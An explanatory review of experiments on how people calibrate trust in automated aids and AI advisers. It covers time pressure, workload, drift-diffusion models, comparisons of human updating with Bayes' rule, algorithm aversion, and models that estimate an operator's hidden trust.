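People often rely more on an automated aid under time pressure, and this can improve their decisions. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid more and did as well as it would have alone, or better.

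In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer with no time limit. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% after seeing them for ten.

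This increase could have occurred without any change in trust. Participants knew from the start that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The shorter time limit reduced their own accuracy from about 68% after ten seconds to 63% after two, so they disagreed with the system more often. If their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would have disagreed with it on about 35% of trials with ten seconds and 39% with two, and given way in 42% and 45% of these disagreements. More than half of the increase in changed answers would therefore have come from the additional disagreements, an explanation that Hua and colleagues also point to.

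Participants would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer from the system. With its help, they were right on only 77.6% of the two-second trials. Time pressure did not significantly increase how often they accepted its wrong answers, but the system gave only two wrong answers in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

The results with experts are similar. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. They measured reliance as the shift from an expert's first estimate to the second, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the AI's. For example, an expert who went from 40% to 50% after the AI suggested 60% would have a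 reliance of 0.5.

Experts relied on the AI significantly more when time was short. They abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one in about 7% of cases. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The experts also had less time to look at each image, so their increased reliance does not show that they trusted the AI more. An operator who has only glanced at an alarm may defer to the system because their own judgement is less reliable.

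Other experiments found that time pressure did not increase people's dependence on automation, or that it reduced it. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports no evidence that people depended more on automation under high time pressure. The automation was right 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to depend on it more. The time limit was also milder than in earlier experiments, so people may have needed less help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites work in which people were more likely to drop their first decision and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time to decide. Considering advice takes time, so people in a great hurry may keep their first answer.

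How well rushed people use automation matters more than how much they use it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they judged the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Making the automation more transparent improved accuracy and raised trust, but did not offset the harm done by time pressure.

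### Workload and stated trust

Workload is how much a task demands of a person. A short deadline can raise it, but workload can also be high without a deadline, for example when an operator has to watch four screens at once. A person with two seconds to do one simple task is under time pressure but doesn't have much to keep in mind. Experiments that vary only workload or only time pressure may therefore provide little evidence about the other.

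Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling users' algorithm trust*, varied time pressure and cognitive load, which is the demand on a person's attention and memory. They first had 488 people rate the objectivity of 24 tasks that an algorithm might do, and used the ratings to choose a weight-estimation task. They then tested 51 college students on that task at different levels of both factors. Under time pressure, the students' choices showed more trust in the algorithm, but they rated their trust significantly lower afterwards. Cognitive load had no significant effect on whether they took the algorithm's advice. A further study with 54 people supported the importance of time pressure.

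Under time pressure, the students relied on the algorithm more but rated it lower, so their choices alone would suggest that haste increases trust, while their ratings would suggest that it reduces trust. The checking rule can explain the greater reliance but not the lower ratings, since a deadline is not evidence that an algorithm is inaccurate. Perhaps the students disliked depending on an algorithm they had no time to examine, and their ratings reflected this. To find out whether their trust belief had changed, the researchers would have needed to ask them for the probability that the algorithm's next estimate would be good enough.

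Choices and ratings can also diverge without time pressure. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of decision support. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings did.

Pilots showed a similar gap between trust and behaviour in a study for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty Army aviators in four simulated trials of about five minutes each. The aviators did four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of them to automation that was right either 70% or 90% of the time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

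The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. They rated their workload 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They used it about equally at both levels of reliability.

These results fit the idea that busy operators change what they do while their trust stays the same. But the researchers asked about trust only after each trial, not when a prompt appeared, so they could not show that trust stayed constant as workload rose. A sample of 17 is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship between trust and use. Aviators who used the automation more got better scores but did not report a lower workload, so if they handed over tasks simply to reduce their workload, it did not work.

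High workload can also go with lower trust. For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy. An automated map favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Afterwards, students who reported a higher workload also reported less trust in the map. The relationship was modest. Trust was a quarter of a standard deviation lower for each additional standard deviation of workload, after allowing for perceived risk and general trustingness.

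Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether the map was trustworthy may have been too much extra work for students who were already busy. But distrusting the map may just as well have made the decision feel harder. The researchers did not vary workload or time pressure, and the answers to their workload questions were not very consistent with each other. The students also made only one decision, so the study could not show how they would have learned from the map's successes and failures.

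A more recent study of such learning, *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (August 2026), examined whether cognitive load affects some ways of updating trust more than others. According to its subtitle, it found evidence for "selective pathway effects". Such effects would matter for the Beta model because a single discount k reduces the weight of every case by the same share. If load made an operator halve the weight of successes but not failures, six right verdicts and four wrong ones would lower trust from 80% to 65%. If it halved only the weight of failures, trust would fall to 78%. Researchers would still have to test whether a deadline has the same effect as cognitive load.

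### Evidence-accumulation models

Response times can help to distinguish a person who gathers less evidence from one who makes poorer use of it. Evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists fit to choices and response times together, describe a decision as a running total that moves up or down as evidence comes in. The person chooses one option when the total reaches an upper boundary and the other when it reaches a lower one. The most common version, the drift diffusion model, has four main parameters:

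- The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which the total moves.
- The boundary separation is the distance between the two boundaries, and represents caution.
- The starting point is where the total begins, and represents an initial leaning towards one option.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the question and pressing a button.

The model's running total can represent a belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds by likelihood ratios, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Suppose an operator starts with even odds that the alarm system is sound rather than faulty, and will approve it once they are 95% sure that it is sound. A correct verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so seven in a row would be enough. If a deadline leads the operator to settle for 75%, three would be enough.

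Lower boundaries make people less accurate, but so does a slower drift. Suppose the total starts midway between the boundaries and random noise adds a variance of 1 per second. The probability of choosing correctly is then:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−drift rate × boundary separation))

The table shows what happens when either parameter falls by half. The times leave out the non-decision time.

| Drift rate | Boundary separation | Correct choices | Average decision time |
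|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |

Halving either the drift rate or the distance between the boundaries reduces accuracy from 88% to 73%, so a researcher could not tell the two changes apart from the choices alone. The response times are very different, because a person with closer boundaries stops early, while a person with a slower drift takes longer to reach a boundary.

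Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, applied this kind of model to choices between AI and human advisers. For each of 30 hypothetical scenarios, some factual and some personal, 102 Colombian students moved a slider towards an AI such as ChatGPT or towards a person. The average drift rate was −1.26 for the factual scenarios and 0.70 for the personal ones, where negative numbers favour the AI. The starting point was 0.52 for both, on a scale where 0.5 is midway, and the boundary separation was 2.94 for factual scenarios and 3.37 for personal ones.

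Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the students' preferences came from how they processed each scenario and not from an initial bias. However, the design of their model made them likely to reach this conclusion, because it let the drift rate and boundary separation vary between scenarios but not the starting point. A student who already believed that chatbots are good with facts could apply that belief only after reading that the question was factual, so the belief would appear in the drift rate. A student could therefore have strong prior trust in chatbots and still have a neutral starting point.

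The study modelled choices, not how people learn about a system. The students never saw an AI succeed or fail, so they had no new evidence about its accuracy. The researchers also did not vary time pressure. *Automated decision aids* is closer to the operator's situation, because its participants used aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. The fitted model suggested that people mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but added the more reliable aid's advice directly to their running total. People who did this more also reported more trust.

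Time pressure seems to lower decision thresholds. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people choose repeatedly among four options with uncertain payoffs. Some rounds had no time limit, and others allowed 400 milliseconds per choice. Under the time limit, people repeated their previous choice more often and were less drawn to options they were uncertain about. In the researchers' model, lower decision thresholds accounted for the faster choices.

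Participants saw only the payoff of the option they had chosen, so when they repeated a choice, they learned less about the other three. The experiment did not involve an automated system, but a rushed operator who keeps judging alarms alone out of habit would similarly gain little evidence about a new system, even if they thought it might well be better than they were.

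## How people's updating compares with Bayes' rule

An operator whose trust falls from 80% to 76% after an error may have reacted too little or by the right amount, depending on the strength of the operator's prior. Bayes' rule requires a fall to about 73% if the prior carried the weight of ten observed cases, and to about 76% if it carried the weight of 20. Researchers therefore have to measure prior strength before they can say whether people follow the rule. Most trust experiments have not measured it, but the one by Biswas and colleagues did.

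### Measuring prior strength

The researchers recruited 240 adults in the United States to work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer alone or let the AI answer, and then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. Finally, they estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

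Before each task, participants gave a starting estimate. They also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. In the Beta-binomial model, someone whose prior has level m and strength S would go to (S × m + 1) ÷ (S + 1) after a right answer and to (S × m) ÷ (S + 1) after a wrong one. The difference between the two is 1 ÷ (S + 1), whatever the level, so:

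prior strength = 1 ÷ (belief if right − belief if wrong) − 1

If a person starts at 80% and would go up to 81.8% or down to 72.7%, the two updated answers are 9.1 percentage points apart. That gap is one eleventh, so the person's prior strength is 10.

The researchers could then calculate how far each trial should have moved each participant:

Bayesian step = (outcome − previous belief) ÷ (prior strength + t)

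The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the trial number. The previous belief is what a perfect Bayesian with the same prior would have believed just before that trial. For the person who starts at 80% with a strength of 10, an AI error on the first trial gives (0 − 0.80) ÷ 11, a fall of 7.3 percentage points.

Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in belief that Bayes' rule prescribes with the changes participants reported. If participants had followed the rule, a line fitted to the reported changes against the prescribed ones would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.52, so an error that should have lowered a belief by 7.3 points lowered it by about 3.8.

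### Does a slope of one half show conservatism?

Giving evidence too little weight has the same effect as having a stronger prior. If a person with a prior strength of 10 gives every case half its proper weight, their beliefs will match those of a perfect Bayesian with a prior strength of 20 after any series of outcomes. The finding of conservatism therefore depends entirely on whether the hypothetical questions measured prior strength correctly.

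Participants' answers may not have reflected the true strength of their priors. They answered the two questions together, and some may have assumed that their answers should clearly differ. A person whose true prior strength is 20 should give answers 4.8 points apart. If they exaggerated the gap to 9.1 points, the formula would assign them a strength of 10, and their later updates would look about half as large as they should be, even if they followed Bayes' rule exactly.

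Many people would also answer in round numbers. Someone who starts at 80% might say 85% if the AI is right and 75% if it is wrong. No Beta prior fits both answers, because at 80% an error should lower the belief four times as much as a success raises it. The prior would need a strength of 3 to fit the first answer, 15 to fit the second, and 9 to fit the 10-point gap between them.

The researchers had anticipated incoherent answers, and their strict quality check kept only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates. A more lenient check kept 5,670 and gave a slope of 0.47. Assuming a prior strength for some of the people who had failed the check gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. The result therefore doesn't depend much on whom the researchers included. But all these versions took most people's prior strengths from the hypothetical questions, so any bias in those answers would affect all of them.

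Even random mistakes in measuring prior strength would lower the slope. Suppose two people both have a prior strength of 10 and update perfectly, but their answers give strengths of 5 and 20. If they start at the same level of trust and both see the system make an error, the line that best fits their first updates has a slope of about 0.65.

People reacted less than their own predictions implied they should, which is inconsistent whatever their true prior strength was. But the practical effect over ten trials is modest. Someone who started the grammar task at 70% with a strength of 10, and saw the AI get three answers out of ten right, should have ended at 50%. If they gave each answer half weight, they would have ended at 57%. Most of the remaining gap from the true 30% would come from their starting estimate.

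### Estimates that did not change

*The Belief Update Gate*, by the same researchers, examined individual trials and found that 67.3% of the estimates had not changed at all. The slope in this analysis was 0.494 overall, but 0.949 among the estimates that did change. An average slope of one half therefore does not mean that people made a change of about half the right size after each trial.

A change in a person's reported belief can reflect earlier evidence as well as the latest answer, so it doesn't show that people update almost perfectly whenever they update. Suppose a person starts with Beta(8, 2), follows Bayes' rule exactly and reports their belief to the nearest 10%. After four right answers, their belief goes from 80% to 81.8%, 83.3%, 84.6% and 85.7%. They would report 80% three times and then 90%. The last answer raised their belief by about one point but their report by ten, because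 rounding had hidden the earlier increases.

The unchanged estimates could therefore come from people who learned nothing from a trial, people who learned a little but rounded to the same estimate, or people who didn't bother to move the slider. The data cannot separate these explanations. Estimates were much more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. Changes were also somewhat more common in the first three trials of a task (about 37% of estimates) than later (29% to 33%). Rounding would produce both patterns, since Bayesian updates are larger after surprises and shrink as evidence accumulates.

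Rounding is a less plausible explanation for the participants who never changed an estimate within any of the three tasks. Their initial estimates missed the AI's true accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points, about the same as the other participants' 30.5. By the end of each task, the others had reduced their average error to 21.1 points. A person who rounded to the nearest ten would usually have had to change their estimate at some point, especially on the grammar task, where the AI was wrong seven times out of ten.

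### Carry-over, disposition and delegation

Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief about 3 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues count this as a bias because they had set the rational amount at zero. But under the rule for carrying trust over between tasks, three points in ten is correct if the assistant's accuracies on the two tasks have similar spreads and a correlation of about 0.3. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the accuracies by hand, so they could reasonably suspect that an assistant that was good at one task would be somewhat better than average at another.

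Some of the three points may not be carry-over, because people who give high estimates on one task may give high estimates on all of them. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the figure fell to 0.4 points in ten, which they could not distinguish from zero. That comparison probably underestimates carry-over, though. A person who happened to start their second task with a high estimate would tend to end it high as well, while the start of their third task would look low by comparison.

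The AI's accuracy on the previous task provides better evidence of carry-over, because the researchers varied the task order and a participant's general optimism could not affect the AI's accuracy. Each extra 10 points of accuracy raised the starting belief on the next task by about 0.9 points. By this estimate, people who came to travel planning from the picture questions started about five points higher than those who came from grammar. Beliefs therefore carried over to some extent, but the experiment cannot show whether they did so too much.

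Starting beliefs also depended on participants' general tendency to trust automation, which they had reported in a questionnaire. Each extra point on its five-point scale went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher, so two people who were two points apart on the scale would start about 17 points apart. If both had a prior strength of 10 and followed Bayes' rule, seeing the same ten outcomes would reduce the difference to about 8 points. If they gave each outcome half the weight Bayes' rule does, the difference would still be about 11 points.

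In a model that included both trust in the AI and self-confidence, the odds of letting the AI answer were 21% higher when a person's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and 14% lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher. These directions fit the rule that an operator should rely on a system when they trust it more than themselves, but the response was much weaker than the rule implies. According to this model, someone who delegated half the time when they thought the AI was 50% accurate would still answer alone about a third of the time when they thought it was 90% accurate. Some of this may be due to the self-confidence question, which asked about people's ability to complete the task correctly, not their chance of getting the next item right.

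### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

People's trust can also respond to things that are not evidence about the system. The memory experiment by Yang and colleagues provides two possible examples. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later tried to identify which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen. For each pair they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

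| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

Failures changed trust about three times as much as comparable successes did, as Bayes' rule predicts for someone who expects the aid to be right 75% of the time. If the ratings were probabilities, a Bayesian with a prior strength of about 4 would also make changes of roughly this size, on average, over 40 trials. Yang and colleagues did not measure prior strength, so we cannot tell from their results whether people reacted too much or too little overall.

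The differences among the failures are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Participants' trust fell by 5.0 points when they had the right answer but changed it on the aid's advice, and by only 3.7 points when they kept the right answer, although the aid was equally wrong in both cases. This is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision or an adviser by the outcome instead of by the quality of the decision or advice. An operator with this bias who catches most of an alarm system's errors in time would trust the system more than its record justifies.

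Yang and colleagues did not find outcome bias after successes. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants took the aid's good advice and by 1.6 when they rejected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the contrast effect, people's judgement of one thing depends on what they compare it with. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. Failures lowered trust by 5.0 points when the first answer had been right and by 4.2 when it had been wrong, although the evidence for a difference after failures was weak.

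Yang and colleagues treat the contrast effect as a bias, but it could be good Bayesian reasoning. A person's own mistake is a sign that the question was hard. Suppose a sound aid is right on 99% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, and a faulty aid is right on 90% and 50%. The likelihood ratios in favour of a sound aid are then:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 1.1 | 1.8 |
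| Aid is wrong | 1/10 | 1/5 |

The participants' trust rose more after the aid succeeded on a hard question and fell more after it failed on an easy one, as it should if they expected more errors on hard questions. That expectation was reasonable because they knew that the aid was imperfect but not how its errors arose.

Difficulty cannot explain the outcome bias in the same way. People were probably more willing to give up a right answer when they were unsure of it, which would tend to happen on harder questions. The aid's failures when people gave up a right answer should therefore have lowered trust less than its other failures, but they lowered it more.

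### Recency and the order of evidence

In the Beta-binomial model, the order of the evidence does not matter. People may instead learn by a simpler method that psychologists call prediction-error learning. It moves the belief a fixed fraction of the way towards each outcome:

new belief = old belief + rate × (outcome − old belief)

The Bayesian step is also a fraction of the difference between the outcome and what the person expected, but that fraction shrinks with every case. With a fixed rate, older evidence counts less and the latest counts most, a pattern known as recency. At a rate of 10%, an operator who starts at 80% and sees six right verdicts and four wrong ones would end at 59% if the wrong ones came last and at 75% if they came first.

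There is good evidence that trust responds to how a system's performance compares with what people expected. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), people tried to spot deepfakes with advice from an AI. A computational model of their choices suggested that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed over time based on their expectations of its ability. This finding fits both Bayesian updating and prediction-error learning, so it does not show which one people use.

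*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) looked more directly at the effect of order. Eighty people searched a hidden grid for unusual circles alongside an automated searcher. Depending on its colour, the searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it had found. Participants rated their trust after each of 63 trials. The searcher's ability varied from trial to trial for one group, but stayed constant for 21 trials at a time for the other.

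In the first group, where trust ran from 0 to 1, a model that predicted trust only from the current searcher's ability had a typical error of 0.097. Adding information from earlier trials reduced this to 0.067. In the second group, the error fell from 0.062 to 0.048. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that recency may be involved, but their results don't establish it, because a perfect Bayesian's trust would also depend on earlier trials. The extra information helped much less when they applied a model fitted to one group to the other. The model that included earlier trials, when fitted to the first group, predicted the second group's trust slightly worse than the simple model did.

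A stricter test would be to show two groups the same successes and failures in opposite orders and compare their final trust. Biswas and colleagues placed the AI's errors at random positions within each task, so their data could approximate this test. If recency is strong, then among people who saw the same number of errors, those who saw most of them late should have ended with lower estimates than those who saw most of them early.

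Giving recent outcomes more weight is a mistake only if the system's accuracy is constant. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reports that people's learning is sensitive to how changeable the environment is, as it should be, but that people differ substantially in how they learn. An experimenter who keeps a system's accuracy fixed without telling participants may therefore mistake sensible caution about change for a bias.

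### Algorithm aversion

Some well-known experiments appear to show the opposite of conservatism. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Biswas and colleagues describe this as a fall in trust beyond what Bayesian updating would suggest.

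Whether trust falls too far after an error depends on what the operator expected beforehand. One error should lower an operator's trust in an alarm system from 99% to 66% if their prior counts for only as much as two observations. If they thought a colleague was right 80% of the time, they should then prefer the colleague. Someone who has watched only the system can therefore come to prefer a colleague after one error without violating Bayes' rule.

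This defence is much weaker for people who saw both perform. Suppose the same operator also gives the colleague a prior strength of 2, then sees the system judge 14 of 20 alarms correctly and the colleague 11. Their trust should be about 73% in the system and 57% in the colleague. They should be disappointed in the system but still choose it. To justify choosing the colleague, they would need another belief, such as that people learn from their mistakes and the system does not.

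Later work suggests that the aversion is far from universal. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a fake news article a human had written, with advice from ChatGPT, their peers or experts in linguistics. They relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers. Whether they relied more on ChatGPT or on the experts varied between rounds of the experiment, and in a further round in 2025 they preferred the experts. Whether people prefer an algorithm or a person therefore seems to depend on the particular algorithm and person.

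But that study compares sources of advice, and the original claim was about how people react after seeing an algorithm fail. Two other results are more relevant to that claim. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, most of the students followed a language model that had just been wrong four times in a row. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the AI make twelve errors in 30 trials. If the measure of prior strength is right, they reacted too weakly to its performance.

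### How people can under-react and over-react

The same person can react too little to some evidence and too much to other evidence. Griffin and Tversky's account, in which people attend to how extreme the evidence is and neglect how much of it there is, predicts both errors. A fixed learning rate also produces both. For example, an operator with a prior strength of 4 might always move their trust 5% of the way towards each outcome. Bayes' rule requires a move of 20% after the first case, 5% after the sixteenth and about 2% after the fortieth, so the operator reacts too little to the first 15 cases and too much to every case after the sixteenth. Researchers who ran only ten trials would call this operator conservative, while those who began measuring after the sixteenth would find overreaction.

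How much people update can also depend on their initial belief. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's opinion on whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and then gave a new estimate. These beliefs are about the photograph rather than the AI, but the experiment is unusually large, with 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs.

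People who were already nearly certain hardly changed their minds when the AI agreed with them, but they made the largest changes of anyone when it disagreed. If the AI's opinion has the same likelihood ratio whatever the person believed before, Bayes' rule predicts larger changes from people who were unsure. With a ratio of 4 to 1, a belief of 50% should rise by 30 points to 80%, while a belief of 5% should rise by only 12 points to about 17%.

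Kovach and colleagues stress that there is no single Bayesian answer, because people who don't know how an AI produces its outputs could assume many different likelihood ratios. But the pattern was the same for the roughly half of participants who received details of the AI's accuracy, including how often it output "over 21" for each age group.

One rule fitted the results better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a person moves part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with the AI's judgement. Suppose "more likely over 21" means a probability of at least 50%, and a person moves 30% of the way. They would go from 5% to 18.5% or from 45% to 46.5%, but would stay at 70%. An operator who updated this way on evidence about an alarm system would ignore correct verdicts while their trust was high, then react sharply to an error.

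### Explanations for the departures from Bayes' rule

Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that could make people's updates differ from Bayes' rule. Each would produce a different pattern of deviations and call for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | No change after many cases, full changes after others | Higher stakes or more prominent feedback |
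| Noisy mental sampling | Estimates that vary without new evidence and stay too close to 50% | More time to bring cases to mind |
| Order effects | Different final trust when the same evidence comes in a different order | A running total of successes and failures |
| Doubt about the feedback | Smaller changes when the feedback seems wrong | A way for people to check the feedback themselves |

On the inattention account, people may ignore some evidence because taking it in requires effort. Someone who overlooked half the trials and updated fully after the rest would have an overall slope of one half, and a slope of 1 among the estimates that changed. This resembles the results in *The Belief Update Gate*, but people do not seem to have overlooked trials at random. If they had missed a random two thirds, the overall slope would have been about 0.3 instead of 0.49. They mostly left their estimates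 unchanged when the required change was small, which could be a sensible way to save effort or a result of rounding.

According to noisy-sampling models, people estimate probabilities by bringing a few cases to mind. In one simple version, a person brings two cases to mind and then, to be cautious about the small sample, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If their underlying belief is p, their estimates average (2p + 1) ÷ 4, so when p changes, the average estimate changes by half as much.

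Sampling would look like conservatism in many experiments, but probably not in the one by Biswas and colleagues. It would also bring the answers to the hypothetical questions closer together. A person with a strength of 10 would give answers about 4.5 points apart on average, instead of 9.1, and the formula would assign them a strength of about 21. Their small updates would then appear to be the right size. Sampling should also make estimates change from trial to trial even when nothing justified a change, but two thirds of the reported estimates stayed exactly the same. Sampling could still have lowered the slope indirectly, by adding random error to the measured strengths.

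In Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, people keep a running belief and adjust it towards each new piece of evidence. Early or late evidence can count for more, depending on the weights. The model predicts that late evidence will count for more when people give a new estimate after every piece of evidence, as they do in most experiments on trust, so asking for repeated estimates may produce some of the recency effect. Biswas and colleagues think that this kind of adjustment from an initial belief, together with selective attention, may explain their results. But a model in which every outcome shifts the belief a little needs an added assumption, such as rounding, to explain why most estimates didn't move.

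Doubt about the feedback produces conservatism, as Noor and Yang's model describes. It also fits the difference between what participants predicted and what they did. In the hypothetical questions, the researchers asked participants to suppose that the AI's answer was correct or incorrect, which left nothing to doubt. In the trials themselves, the researchers told them the correct answer, but a participant who was sure that a sentence was grammatical may not have believed feedback that it wasn't. Estimates changed more often on trials in which participants had answered correctly themselves, so that the feedback agreed with their own judgement, but they may also have been paying closer attention on those trials. Repeating the experiment with arithmetic problems, where anyone can verify the answer, would help to separate the two explanations, because it should remove most of the doubt without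 removing the inattention.

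## Models fitted to operators' trust

In the models covered so far, the operator uses Bayes' rule to estimate the system's accuracy. Researchers also use the phrase "Bayesian model of trust" for models in which an observer, usually a computer program, uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much the operator trusts the system. The operator being studied may not reason by Bayes' rule at all.

### Estimating an operator's hidden trust

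Asking operators to rate their trust every few minutes would interrupt their work, so a program that estimated trust from their behaviour would be useful. Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo, short for Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, does this for a person who supervises a robot and sometimes steps in to help it. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, the model treats trust as a hidden quantity that changes after each period of work:

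expected trust = previous trust + constant + weight × robot's performance + another weight × change in performance

OPTIMo also gives the probability that the supervisor will intervene, which depends on their trust, how it has just changed and whether the robot has switched tasks. The supervisor can report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, or give a rating. The model uses Bayes' rule to combine all this evidence into a probability for each possible level of trust.

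In this model, each good performance by the robot adds the same amount to the supervisor's trust, whether they have watched it once or a thousand times. The supervisor therefore does not follow Bayes' rule, since a Bayesian's trust would change less with each observation.

For the alarm system, suppose a program initially assigns equal probabilities to the operator's trust being high or low. Operators with high trust investigate 20% of verdicts, and those with low trust investigate 60%. If the operator accepts three verdicts in a row, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 ÷ 0.4)³, or 8 to 1, which raises the probability of high trust to 89%. But if a rush of alarms has reduced the investigation rates to 5% and 15%, the ratio is only about 1.4 to 1, and the probability is 58%. A program that didn't account for the rush would still calculate 89%, overestimating the probability that trust is high.

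A robot can also act on its estimate of a person's trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot helping to clear a table started with plastic bottles and moved a wine glass only when it estimated that the person trusted it enough. A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, and a person with low initial trust stopped it. But success at an easy task is weak evidence about a harder one, so a person who knew why the robot had started with the bottles should not have become much more confident that it could move the glass.

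### A Beta model with personal weights

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) combined the two kinds of model. In their model, a person's trust changes much as it does in the Beta-binomial model, and an observer uses Bayesian methods to learn how strongly that person reacts.

The model describes each person with two starting counts, a and b, and two weights. Each success adds the person's success weight to a, and each failure adds their failure weight to b. Their predicted trust is a ÷ (a + b), as before.

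In the standard model both weights are 1. Suppose an operator starts with counts of 8 and 2, and has a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 2. A right verdict raises their trust from 80% to 82%, as usual, but a wrong one lowers it to 67% instead of 73%. More experience does not correct this. If a system's accuracy is r, trust eventually settles at:

r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

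For a system that is right 80% of the time, this operator's trust would settle at 67%, whereas an operator with equal weights would settle at 80%.

The observer estimates a person's four numbers from some of that person's trust ratings. The model treats each rating as a random draw from the person's Beta distribution at that point, so the probability of the actual ratings depends on the four numbers. The observer combines this probability with a prior based on people who have already used the system, and chooses the four numbers with the highest posterior probability.

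In this model, the Beta distribution therefore represents how widely the operator's ratings scatter, whereas earlier it represented the operator's uncertainty about the system's accuracy. Multiplying both starting counts and both weights by ten would leave predicted trust unchanged but make the expected scatter much smaller. The total of a fitted person's starting counts is their prior strength only if both weights are 1.

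### The test with four drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, and could see only one task at a time. The drones raised an alert when they detected a threat, and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after every trial.

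The researchers predicted each person's ratings in turn, using data from the other 38 people to set the prior. The model received the person's first ten ratings and then one new rating every ten trials. Its root mean square error, averaged over participants, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage that these figures don't show. To give all the models the same information, Guo and Yang removed every input about the person's behaviour, including interventions, which OPTIMo was designed to use. Their model predicts ratings better when given only the drones' performance and occasional ratings, but OPTIMo might do better where people can step in.

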